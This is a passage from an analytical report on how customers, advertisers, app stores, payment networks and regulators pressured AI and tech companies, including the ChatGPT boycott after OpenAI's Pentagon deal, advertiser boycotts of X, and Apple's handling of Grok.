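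OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that the department had accepted limits similar to those Anthropic wanted. Many ChatGPT users still thought OpenAI had taken advantage of a rival's punishment, or doubted that the limits would hold.

Users reacted immediately. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates of app use from the company Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones at nearly four times the previous day's rate. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude rose to first place in Apple's US app store, from 124th a month earlier, and on Monday more Americans downloaded it than ChatGPT for the first time. By then it was also the most popular app in the country across all phone systems, according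 to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, suggested that OpenAI might have handed its biggest rival a victory. Some of Claude's new users were presumably rewarding Anthropic rather than punishing OpenAI. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* calls this a "buycott", in which supporters of a company's position deliberately buy from it.

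#### How much business OpenAI lost

The most dramatic numbers are a poor measure of how many customers OpenAI lost. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so even four times as many may be a small share of its users. If one user in 5,000 normally removed ChatGPT each day (an invented figure), the surge would have raised that to about four in 5,000.

Other figures in Lee's article suggest a modest loss. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell by 13% on Saturday but was only 2% lower than a week earlier, so some of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell further, and by Sunday they were 17% lower than a week earlier. Worldwide, the number of people using the app rose by 3% on Monday.

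ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's. If Claude had doubled its audience entirely with users who left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its own.

Within days, a campaign called QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had joined its boycott. That total included people who had signed up, people who had shared the campaign's messages, and people who said they had cancelled a subscription. Sensor Tower's figures stop on 3 March and don't count paid cancellations, so they can't show how much revenue OpenAI lost or how many people later returned.

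#### The amended terms

On Monday 2 March, three days after announcing the agreement, Altman said OpenAI was amending it. He admitted that the company had rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new wording barred the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman also said Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the systems.

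This was a partial concession. The word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that the Pentagon describes as incidental, and people outside the United States got no new protection. The limit on autonomous weapons still applied only where law or the Pentagon's own policy required human control, and the Pentagon can change its policy. OpenAI also kept the contract that many boycotters objected to.

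The timing makes it likely that the backlash led to the amendment, and Altman's apology supports this. The effect of losing customers is harder to separate from that of staff pressure, because employees were objecting at the same time. xAI offers a limited comparison. Days earlier, it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok in classified systems for any lawful purpose, which was closer to what Anthropic had refused. No comparable exodus of customers followed, and xAI is not known to have changed its terms. But xAI's owner is also much less likely to mind criticism from people who oppose military work, so the comparison cannot show whether OpenAI was responding to the loss of customers or to disapproval.

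The Pentagon accepted the amendment, so OpenAI did not have to choose between its users and its new customer. If the Pentagon had refused, the boycott would have been a much harder test of how far ChatGPT's users could push the company.

#### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Anthropic had to choose between keeping its safeguards and avoiding its largest potential loss, because the Pentagon, a customer, wanted it to remove safeguards. In the earlier model, the Pentagon's threat belongs in pL along with Apple's threat to remove xAI's app, although Apple objected to too few safeguards.

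An owner who weighed only money would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Even if the whole $200 million from the contract had arrived in the first half of 2026, it would have been just over 1% of Anthropic's revenue for those six months. But Anthropic told a court in March that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Anthropic had a motive to emphasise its losses because it was asking the court for help, but it also had to be able to defend its figures.

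The new app users were unlikely to make up for a loss on that scale. In-app revenue from Claude rose by 28% one day and 25% the next, according to Lee, but Anthropic earns most of its money from metered use, mostly by businesses. When it refused, Anthropic also could not have known how the public would react. Its leaders' convictions, or their fear that staff would leave if the company gave in, explain the decision better than a plan to win customers from ChatGPT.

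Anthropic has had mixed results in court against the supply chain risk designations it received for its refusal. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one in September. The court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

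A government can punish a supplier in ways that other customers cannot. ChatGPT's users could only withdraw their own business, while the Pentagon could cancel its contract with Anthropic and also make it risky for other companies to deal with Anthropic. Other AI companies could see the consequences of refusing.

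## Advertisers who withdraw

Advertisers are customers too, but they pay for the attention of a company's users. Armour and colleagues found that a bank's ordinary customers may not mind much if the bank harms strangers. But a car maker has a reason to mind if its advertisement runs beside a terrorist's video, because anyone can photograph the two together. The industry's term for avoiding such pairings is "brand safety". Agencies buy space for many brands at once, so one agency's decision can remove dozens of advertisers in an afternoon. The platform then loses revenue until it satisfies or replaces them.

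Losing advertisers hurts a company only if advertising supplies a large share of its income. The advertisers who leave also need to be few in number or act together, because platforms sell much of their space by auction, and when one bidder leaves, the next takes the space for slightly less. Advertisers also need another way to reach the same people, or they will lose sales by staying away.

### YouTube in 2017

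In early 2017 The Times of London reported that ads for well-known brands were appearing on extremists' YouTube videos and could earn money for whoever had posted the videos. In March the agency Havas suspended its British clients' spending on Google and YouTube. The British government paused its advertisements, and AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson followed within a week.

Google, YouTube's owner, apologised and promised stricter rules on which videos could carry advertisements, better controls for advertisers and more reviewers. In April it stopped placing advertisements on channels with fewer than 10,000 views. In January 2018 it raised the minimum to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year, which also cost many harmless small channels their income.

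Google never published what it lost, and analysts at Nomura guessed it was up to $750 million, yet YouTube's advertising revenue grew from about $8.2 billion in 2017 to $11.2 billion in 2018. Google probably gave in quickly because it could not know in March how many more brands would leave, and because the change was cheap. Brands mainly wanted their advertisements kept away from the videos, which Google could do without deleting every video they disliked.

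YouTube kept the subscriber rule long after the boycott ended, but its safeguards did not always work. In February 2019 Nestlé, Disney and others paused their YouTube ads over predatory comments under videos of children. AT&T, which had returned the month before, left again. YouTube turned off comments on most videos featuring children within about two weeks.

### Facebook in July 2020

In a campaign called Stop Hate for Profit, civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July 2020 to protest hate speech. More than 1,000 companies joined, including Unilever and Verizon. Zuckerberg told staff he would not change policy because of a threat to any percentage of Facebook's revenue, and predicted that the advertisers would be back "soon enough".

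Facebook had more than nine million advertisers, and the largest hundred supplied 16% of its revenue. If all hundred had left for a month and nobody had taken their space, Facebook would have lost about 1.3% of a year's revenue. Its revenue for July to September rose by 22% to $21.5 billion. The pandemic was pushing shops online, so revenue might have grown faster without the boycott, but any loss was too small to see in the results.

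Facebook still made some concessions. Days before the boycott began, it promised to label posts that broke its rules but that it left up because they were newsworthy, and it banned ads that portrayed ethnic groups or immigrants as a threat. It later created a senior civil rights position and agreed to an outside audit of its brand-safety controls. These steps did not meet the campaign's larger demands, and in January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech.

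### X from 2022 to 2026

Twitter should have been much easier for advertisers to influence. Advertising brought in about 90% of its revenue in 2021, and it relied more than Facebook did on large brands. Many of those brands stopped advertising after Musk took over in October 2022, dismissed about half the staff and restored banned accounts. More left in November 2023, when he endorsed an antisemitic post and the campaign group Media Matters reported that advertisements were appearing beside pro-Nazi material.

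On stage at a New York Times event that month, Musk told marketers who were avoiding X to "go fuck yourself", according to *Elon Musk’s Hard Sell to Advertisers Failed to Move the Needle* (2026).

X's advertising revenue was $4.5 billion in 2021, according to MediaPost. It fell to $2.3 billion in 2023 and $1.73 billion in 2024, then rose slightly to $1.84 billion in 2025. The fall was steeper in Britain, where X's revenue dropped by 66% in 2023 and another 58% in 2024 (Fortune, 2026), leaving about a seventh of the 2022 total.

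Boycotts do not explain all of this, since X had also lost many of its advertising salespeople. But Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* reported that SpaceX itself blamed a "loss of advertising partners" for a $595 million fall in 2024.

The newest figures show another decline in X's advertising revenue. Engadget's *We just got our first real look* (2026) reports $367 million for April to June 2026, down from $426 million a year earlier and $1.08 billion in the same months of 2022. X's advertising chief had said in January that 97 of its top 100 advertisers were back, but revenue could still have fallen if many of them returned with smaller budgets.

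X tried to win advertisers back. Musk hired Linda Yaccarino, who had run advertising sales at NBCUniversal, as chief executive in 2023, and X gave brands more control over which posts appeared near their advertisements. But Musk did not restore the old moderation rules.

| | YouTube, 2017 | Facebook, July 2020 | X, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising's share of the owner's revenue | 86% | 98% | About 90% in 2021, 5% by mid-2026 |
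| Revenue lost | Unpublished; one estimate was up to $750 million | Too little to see in the results | About $2.7 billion a year by 2025, compared with 2021 |
| Main concession | Fewer videos carry advertisements | Labels, an advertising rule, an audit and a civil rights post | Tools for avoiding particular posts |
| Persistence | Rules lasted, but new failures followed | Meta loosened its speech rules in 2025 | Advertisers kept the tools but not the old moderation |

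X lost by far the most and conceded very little, so the size of the loss cannot have decided these cases. Google could satisfy its advertisers cheaply, but Musk would have had to give up the looser moderation he had given as a reason for buying Twitter. The simple model of costs and losses counts only the profit an owner would lose by conceding, so it underestimates how long an owner like Musk will hold out.

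### X sues the advertisers

Musk also attacked the advertisers' ability to act together. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, had set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to write common standards for keeping advertisements away from harmful content. X announced in July 2024 that it had rejoined GARM. In August X sued the federation and several members, alleging that an illegal boycott had cost it billions of dollars.

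GARM closed two days later. It said it could not afford to fight the case, according to Webster (2024) in *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*. X added more defendants in February 2025. The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors* lists more than a dozen companies in the case, including Nestlé, Lego and Shell.

X may also have gained some advertising revenue by threatening to sue. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Verizon had promised to spend at least $10 million on the platform after X threatened it with a lawsuit.

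Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case in March 2026. She found that X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent, even if it had lost revenue or had to cut its prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). A central part of her reasoning, quoted in Legal Reader's *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers* (2026), was that X had not alleged that the boycott would help a rival social network corner the market for advertising space. The same federal district court dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*.

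X appealed, but dropped its claims in a settlement on 29 July, as Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026) reported. Despite losing in court, X got rid of GARM, the body that had coordinated its critics, and the federation promised not to revive it or create anything similar.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The US government has also restricted advertising agencies. As a condition of letting Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the merged agency from withholding advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, unless an individual client expressly tells it to. The FTC (2025) approved the final order in September 2025, and a monitor checks that the agency complies.

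The final wording is broader than the first draft. It covers viewpoints about whether news reporting is true, according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*. An agency that steers all its clients away from a site because the site publishes falsehoods could therefore be in breach.

In April 2026 the FTC and several states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding since 2018 to impose common brand-safety standards. All three settled, and WPP said it neither admitted nor denied the claims. The orders from those settlements are now final. Havas, which suspended its clients' YouTube spending in 2017, has agreed to a similar order, which the FTC describes as still a proposal. If finalized, it would put all of the "Big Six" agencies under such orders.

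#### Restraint of trade or protected choice

One argument against coordinated boycotts is that they weaken competition between advertising agencies. An agency that refuses good advertising space on its own risks losing clients to agencies that will buy it. That risk disappears if all the large agencies refuse together, because clients have no other large agency to switch to. The American Action Forum, a think tank, sets out this argument and adds that a boycott is easier to organise in an industry with fewer competitors. The FTC also argues that publishers who lose advertising may have to produce less for their readers.

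The opposing argument is that deciding whose speech to pay for is a form of expression. Public Knowledge (2025), a digital rights group, told the FTC that the Omnicom condition violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and association. It called the order an "unconstitutional condition", meaning that the government would approve the merger only if the companies gave up a right. It also argued that the FTC had misunderstood how agencies place advertisements.

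American precedents partly support each side. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county seeking equal treatment. In 1990 it refused to protect lawyers who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until they got higher fees. Brands that leave X are businesses, like the lawyers, but they are not demanding more money for themselves. Boyle based the ruling on antitrust harm, and the agencies settled, so no court decided in either case whether the Constitution protects this kind of boycott.

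A brand can still leave a platform on its own, and its agency can follow that instruction, but agreeing on shared standards has become much riskier in the United States. The Omnicom order probably does not stop an agency from acting on a decision to avoid sexualised images of children, because such a decision is hard to call ideological. Executives who saw GARM close may still prefer not to take the risk.

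### Advertising in AI products

Frontier AI companies differ enormously in how much they depend on advertisers.

| Company | Advertising's share of revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 98% | Third quarter of 2025 |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | 73% | 2025 |
| SpaceX's AI business, which includes xAI and X | 57%, then 14% | 2025, then second quarter of 2026 |
| SpaceX as a whole | 10%, then 5% | 2025, then second quarter of 2026 |
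| OpenAI | Under 1% (estimate) | Spring 2026 |

The figures for advertising's share of revenue at SpaceX compare X's advertising with the revenue in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended listing document, and in Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). That share fell so quickly mainly because SpaceX began renting out far more computing power. If advertising held steady in the third quarter, it was less than 5% of the $7.6 billion in AI revenue that Gerut reported.

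OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It said that advertisers would not influence answers and that ads would be kept away from conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics. By spring, ad sales were running at about $100 million a year, compared with total revenue of roughly $24 billion a year. Advertising's share of revenue has probably grown since then.

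According to early reports, advertisers had to commit at least $200,000, so OpenAI started with a few large buyers. They could leave together fairly easily, but they were not yet worth much to the company. If OpenAI comes to earn as much from advertising as Facebook does, it will probably be by selling to many small businesses, which are harder to organise.

Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. SpaceX reports a single figure for advertising revenue, so it is unclear how much, if any, comes from Grok. According to Social Media Today, SpaceX also expects to "diversify our advertiser base", which would make X less dependent on any one group of brands.

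No AI company is publicly known to have changed a model because advertisers left. The Grok image scandal is the most likely place to find such a case, since SpaceX itself listed "advertiser backlash" in a filing among the risks of Grok's looser modes, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. X's advertising revenue fell by $100 million, or about 23%, in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

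SpaceX attributes that fall to rebuilding its advertising system, which briefly disrupted sales. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* (2026) questions this explanation because the finance chief later credited the same rebuilding for a small rise in the second quarter. The rebuilding could explain both changes if the disruption was temporary, though some brands may also have left over the images. xAI had made its main changes to Grok on X by mid-January, before a quarter's lost sales could have shown up. The AI business also lost $2.5 billion from operations that quarter, so losing another $100 million would have given it little reason to change course.

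Advertisers may also have less to fear from a chatbot than from a social network. A post on X is public, and a campaigner can take a screenshot of the advertisement beside it. A conversation with ChatGPT is usually private, so a brand may never learn what its advertisement appeared under unless a user or a tester publishes the conversation. If brands complain, OpenAI can remove advertisements from the kind of conversation they object to without changing the model, much as Google removed advertisements from extremist videos.

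## App stores, payment networks and other gatekeepers

Apple's App Store, Visa and Mastercard are harder to replace than an advertiser. When one advertiser leaves a platform, another usually buys the space, but in most countries the App Store is the only ordinary way to install an app on an iPhone. Visa and Mastercard are almost as hard to replace for a business that sells to consumers online. These gatekeepers can cause large losses within hours by cutting a company off, but they rarely do this to large companies.

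### How an app store enforces its rules

Apple publishes its rules and the procedure for enforcing them in its *App Review Guidelines*. The main steps are:

1. Rules. Apps may not contain "overtly sexual or pornographic material". Those that carry users' posts must filter objectionable material, respond to complaints and let people block abusers.
2. Review. The developer submits each new version with a description of what has changed, and Apple's staff examine it.
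3. Rejection. Apple refuses a version that breaks the rules, while the previous version normally stays in the store. It will let a bug fix through despite other violations, unless they concern safety or the law.
4. Notice. A rule added in June 2026, which MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) quotes, covers forbidden material that Apple finds in an app already on sale. Apple asks the developer to remove it and to provide a plan for complying in future.
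5. Removal. If the response is inadequate, Apple may take the app out of the store until it improves. Existing copies generally keep working, but nobody new can download the app. For "egregious or repeated behavior", Apple can skip the notice and also expel the developer.
6. Appeal. The developer can appeal to a review board, which is part of Apple. Since 2021, developers have been able to allege political bias when they appeal, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines, Says Developers Can Now Appeal* (2021).

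Google's Play store has a similar procedure, but Android phones can also install apps from elsewhere.

App review works best for software that stays the same after approval. A chatbot's answers come from a model on the company's servers, which the company can change at any time without sending Apple a new version. The company can therefore fix a fault within hours, or loosen a safeguard the day after Apple approves the app. Apple's rules forbid hidden features, and a rule added in October 2026 bars developers from changing what an app does after approval. Apple would have to keep testing a chatbot to enforce that rule against it.

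### Card networks and cloud hosts

Visa and Mastercard rarely deal with a website directly. The website has an account with a bank or payment processor, which promises the network that its customers will follow the network's rules. If a website breaks those rules, the network can fine the bank, and the bank usually passes on the fine or closes the account. The bank may also add the website to a shared list of terminated merchants, which other banks check before accepting a new customer.

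Since October 2021, Mastercard has required banks that serve pornography sites to make sure the sites verify the age and consent of everyone shown, review material before publishing it and resolve complaints within seven working days.

Cloud hosts, which rent out the computers that websites run on, rely on an acceptable-use policy in the customer's contract. A host that finds a violation can ask the customer to fix it, then suspend the service.

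### Why companies take the threat seriously

A gatekeeper can act without a court order because the company has already accepted its rules by contract. The company can sue afterwards, but it loses money while it waits for a ruling. Ofcom's investigation of X has moved much more slowly than a gatekeeper can.

Gatekeepers also remove smaller businesses all the time, so companies know that gatekeepers are able and willing to do it. When Apple announced its October rules, it reported that in the previous year it had blocked more than 150,000 apps with safety problems and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse (developer news page, now headed *Siri AI is now open to all developers*).

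### Five companies that gave way

| Company | What the gatekeeper wanted | Time taken | What changed | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumblr, 2018 | No child sexual abuse material (Apple) | 17 days after removal | Ban on adult content | Tumblr allowed nudity again in 2022, but not explicit sex |
| Facebook, 2019 | Action against the sale of domestic workers (Apple) | Days after a threat | Facebook deleted posts and accounts | Reporters found similar accounts in 2021 |
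| Pornhub, 2020 | No illegal videos (Visa and Mastercard) | 4 days after they withdrew | Only verified users could have videos on the site | Rule stayed and became stricter |
| Parler, 2021 | No incitement to violence (Apple, Google, Amazon) | About 100 days to satisfy Apple | Stricter moderation, especially on iPhones | Parler closed in 2023 |
| Civitai, 2025 | No sexual AI images (card processor) | About a month | Bans on extreme material and on models of real people | Ban stayed, but copies moved elsewhere |

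Apple removed the blogging service Tumblr from its App Store on 16 November 2018 because child sexual abuse material had got past Tumblr's filters. On 3 December Tumblr announced a ban on nearly all adult content, most of which was legal. A blanket ban was easier to enforce than a rule that required moderators to judge each picture, although Tumblr's software flagged many innocent pictures. Visits to the site fell by roughly 30% within a few months.

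A former employee told reporters that Tumblr had been planning that ban for about six months, partly because its owner, Verizon, had trouble selling advertisements beside pornography. Apple therefore probably influenced the timing of the ban more than the decision to impose it. Gatekeepers seem to have mattered more in keeping the ban in place. In 2022 the head of Tumblr's next owner, Automattic, said that app stores and card companies made a return to the old rules impractical.

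Facebook's case is better evidence that a threat changed behaviour. In October 2019, as the BBC prepared to report that people in the Gulf were using Instagram and other apps to sell domestic workers, Apple threatened to remove Facebook and Instagram from its store. Facebook staff worked around the clock to find and delete the posts. According to an internal document that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, the company had known about the problem before the BBC and Apple raised it, yet it had not responded on that scale. But the prospect of embarrassment from the BBC's report may also have prompted the crackdown, which did not last.

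On 4 December 2020 a New York Times column described videos of child abuse and rape on Pornhub. Visa and Mastercard began reviewing their links with the site. On 8 December Pornhub stopped unverified users from uploading, possibly to avoid losing card payments, but the networks cut it off two days later. On 14 December it took down the millions of videos that unverified users had uploaded, which made up most of its library. Campaigners had long demanded such changes. The column and the networks' reviews came too close together to fully separate their effects, but the largest change followed the actual loss of card payments. Pornhub later also required proof of consent from everyone in a video.

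Three gatekeepers acted against Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, within days of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google removed its app on 8 January, Apple removed it on 9 January, and Amazon stopped hosting the site on 10 January. Parler sued Amazon, but a judge refused to order the service restored, and the site stayed offline until mid-February. Apple let the app return in May. Parler's iPhone app hid posts that its software identified as hateful, but people using the website could still choose to see them. xAI similarly restricted Grok first where outsiders could most easily check.

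The closest case to today's AI companies is Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, including small add-ons that teach a model to draw a particular person. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of extreme sexual material, saying its payment partners required this. Its card processor left in May anyway, because Civitai would not remove all sexual AI images. That month Civitai also banned models made to imitate real people, citing new laws as well as the requirements of new payment partners. Users had already saved many of the models, and by July reporters had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models.

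### Why large companies usually keep their place

Apple removed Tumblr and Parler from the App Store but only threatened to remove Facebook and Grok. A gatekeeper might treat a large company more gently for several reasons.

Apple has a financial reason not to remove a chatbot from its app store. Its standard commission is 30%, so it earns $9 from a $30 subscription bought inside an app. But this motive is limited, because Apple's annual revenue is more than $400 billion and no single chatbot supplies much of it. Apple probably has more to lose from annoying its own customers, who expect to find popular apps on an iPhone. In January 2019 it punished Facebook in a way that hardly affected those customers. Facebook had misused a certificate meant for internal apps to distribute one that paid people, including teenagers, for data about their phone use. Apple revoked the certificate, which disabled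 the apps that Facebook's own employees used, and restored it about a day later.

A gatekeeper's political risk also grows with the size of the company it targets. When Musk complained in November 2022 that Apple had threatened to remove Twitter, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said Congress should respond if it did. Musk met Apple's chief executive two days later and called the matter a misunderstanding. Apple also dislikes a bill in Congress that would stop large platforms from favouring their own products. Two senators reintroduced it in June 2026, as MacRumors noted.

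Vague rules make it easier for Apple to do nothing. In its guidelines, Apple promises to reject anything "over the line", which it defines with a judge's remark about obscenity, "I'll know it when I see it". It also threatens to immediately remove services that people use "primarily" for pornography or for objectifying real people. A small app that only undresses people in photographs clearly meets that test, but X and Grok do not, however many such images they produce, because most people use them for something else.

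#### The suit against Apple and OpenAI

Removing Grok could also have strengthened a lawsuit that Musk's companies had already brought. X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025, seeking billions of dollars (Constantin, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, 2026). The suit alleged that Apple's deal with OpenAI, which built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software, illegally shut out rival chatbots. It also accused Apple of "deprioritizing" rivals' apps and refusing xAI a similar integration (MacRumors, *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration*, 2025). Apple and OpenAI answered that their agreement was not exclusive, leaving Apple free to add other chatbots.

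Judge Mark Pittman let the case proceed in November 2025 but stressed that he was not ruling on its merits, CTV News reported. He had already set the trial for October 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements* (2025).

While Apple was privately warning xAI about Grok in January 2026, it was preparing to defend itself against a lawsuit claiming that it had favoured Grok's biggest competitor. Removing the app would have given Musk's lawyers another example of alleged favouritism. Apple could have answered that it was enforcing a published rule, but it had good reason to proceed slowly and keep a record. There is no direct evidence that the lawsuit influenced Apple, and it did not stop Apple from threatening to remove the app.

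On 14 September 2026, Musk's companies asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple in a filing that gave no reason, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). The two sides had reached a confidential settlement, which the court has refused to let OpenAI see, Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports. A jury in Fort Worth will hear the remaining case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese article citing Reuters.

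About a month after the dismissal, Apple tightened its rules on sexual images made with AI. ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines*, a record of changes to the rules, dates the new version to 16 October. The timing is weak evidence that the two events are connected, because the EU's ban on AI systems that make such images was due to take effect on 2 December, which gave Apple a reason to act whether or not Musk was suing it.

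### Small "nudify" apps and large ones

The October rules require apps to prevent and remove intimate images of people who have not consented, including images made with AI. Developers who lack adequate safeguards, or who do not fix a violation after a warning, risk removal. Apple also repeated that its older rules banned nudification apps.

Apple has sometimes enforced that ban only after someone complained. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found dozens of nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores. Apple then removed 28 of them, and let two return after their developers submitted new versions. That same month, Apple gave xAI several chances to improve Grok while the app stayed in the store. Critics say Apple would have been stricter with an individual developer or a start-up, according to heise's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion*.

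In *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the small developer of an AI photo app said it received notice on 25 January 2026 that Apple intended to close its account. The developer stopped using Grok in the app and restricted the app's features while waiting for the review board. This is only the developer's side, and the app may have done something worse than the developer admits. Still, if Apple punishes small apps for what a model produces, their developers have a reason to buy from a supplier with better safeguards, which puts indirect pressure on large AI companies.

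Some of the difference in treatment is defensible. Removing an app that does nothing but undress people doesn't hurt honest users, while removing X would cut off millions who use it for news and conversation. That is a good reason to warn X first, but a weaker one for leaving the offending feature on sale while the company repeatedly tries to fix it, since Apple could demand that X switch off just that feature in the meantime.

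### Should private companies decide?

Many people who want Grok to have better safeguards would still object to Apple deciding what a billion iPhone owners can install. Apple is unelected and runs its own appeals board, and its mistakes can ruin a lawful business. Card networks can do similar damage to lawful speech. In July 2025 the games site itch.io hid thousands of adult games from search results after campaigners complained to payment companies. Valve, which runs the larger games store Steam, also removed some games and said that processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to Mastercard's brand. Mastercard said it had not required restrictions on any game. When a network, a bank and a processor each say another company is responsible, a developer can't easily find out who made the decision or how to contest it.

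Governments can also exploit this power. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, after the attorney general demanded it. Apple cited the safety of officers. The government did not have to persuade a judge that the app was illegal.

The main reply is that gatekeepers already enforce published rules that developers accept when they join. Asking Apple to apply its ban on pornography to Grok gives Apple no new power. If Apple enforces the ban only against small developers, it is still deciding what is allowed, but less fairly. This reply is strong for a specific rule, such as the one against non-consensual intimate images, but weak for a rule against harming a card company's brand, which could cover almost anything unpopular.

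A law can use the gatekeepers' power but leave the decision to a court. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a judge to order payment companies, advertising services or search engines to stop serving a website that breaches its duties under the Act. If that would not be enough, Ofcom can ask for an order requiring internet providers and app stores to block access. The website can defend itself before a judge, and the gatekeepers don't choose whom to target, which answers much of the objection to private companies making these decisions. But going through a court loses most of the speed that makes a private threat effective.

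### Beyond the iPhone

Apple has less leverage when customers can reach a product another way. In its guidelines, Apple recommends "the open Internet" to developers who don't like its rules. In the EU and Japan, developers can also distribute iPhone apps outside Apple's store, and under the February 2026 guidelines, the ban on pornography did not cover those apps. Since October, Apple has said it will also block apps distributed this way if they facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation.

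At Larkspur, the invented voice-cloning company, the indifferent owner limited cloning to paying customers because he faced a 5% chance of losing $1 billion. Suppose Larkspur first persuades most of its customers to use its website, reducing the possible loss to $100 million. The expected loss is now $5 million, which is less than the $8 million cost of even the cheap partial safeguard, so he adds no safeguard.

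Card networks can put pressure on a website that charges consumers, but they have little power over a free service or over sales to large businesses that pay by bank transfer. SpaceX's AI business earns most of its money by renting computers to other companies, so neither an app store nor a card network can threaten much of its income. It also runs its own data centres, so it depends little on cloud hosts. Anthropic is much more vulnerable to pressure from cloud companies because it relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for many of its sales and much of its computing. However, no cloud company is publicly known to have cut off a frontier AI company over a scandal, and these three would lose revenue if they cut off Anthropic.

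Gatekeepers have the least influence over models that anyone can download. As the Civitai case showed, people who copied a model before a site deleted it can still run it on their own computers.

Apple may gain a new way to influence chatbots that run on companies' own servers. It has begun letting any developer connect an app to Siri AI, the new version of its voice assistant, and has promised to publish terms and usage policies. If people come to use other companies' chatbots mainly through Siri, Apple could put pressure on a company by disconnecting a chatbot that broke the rules, while leaving its app in the store.

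## Regulators' inquiries and investigations

Apple could refuse an update to Grok without proving anything to a judge, whereas regulators usually have to begin by asking questions. A company answering those questions can still refuse every change that critics want, but companies often change something anyway.

### What an inquiry can do before any finding

A regulator with the right powers can make a company hand over documents, such as internal tests showing that staff knew about a fault. Lawyers suing on behalf of injured people can then ask for the same documents, and the company can't easily contradict in front of a jury what it told the regulator. Journalists report the inquiry, which keeps the scandal in the news. Managers also learn that someone is considering a penalty, which raises p in the earlier model.

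Answering an inquiry is also expensive, but the expense gives a company a reason to change only if changing would shorten the inquiry. If Larkspur must spend $5 million on lawyers whether or not it turns voice cloning off, an indifferent owner will ignore the $5 million when deciding whether to turn it off. Ofcom gave X a better reason to change when it dropped part of its Grok case after X fixed its age checks. X's owner has also blocked pornography in the Grok app for people with British internet addresses, according to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*, though users can get around the block with a VPN, which disguises their location.

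Some inquiries take so long that a company can safely ignore the outcome. In December 2020, the FTC ordered nine social media and video companies to describe how they used people's data. It did not publish its report until September 2024.

### Letters, orders and investigations

News reports use "probe" for almost any official question, but the legal force varies a great deal.

| | Must the company answer? | Does anyone allege a breach of the law? | Example |
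|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator's letter | No, unless a committee follows it with a subpoena | Sometimes | Senator Josh Hawley to Meta, August 2025 |
| Compulsory information order | Yes | Not necessarily | FTC to seven companies, September 2025 |
| Formal investigation | Yes, if the regulator uses its legal powers | Usually | Ofcom into X over Grok, January 2026 |

A letter from senators can still produce a useful record. Apple voluntarily told three senators how it had dealt with Grok, and its reply is the best evidence of what Apple demanded.

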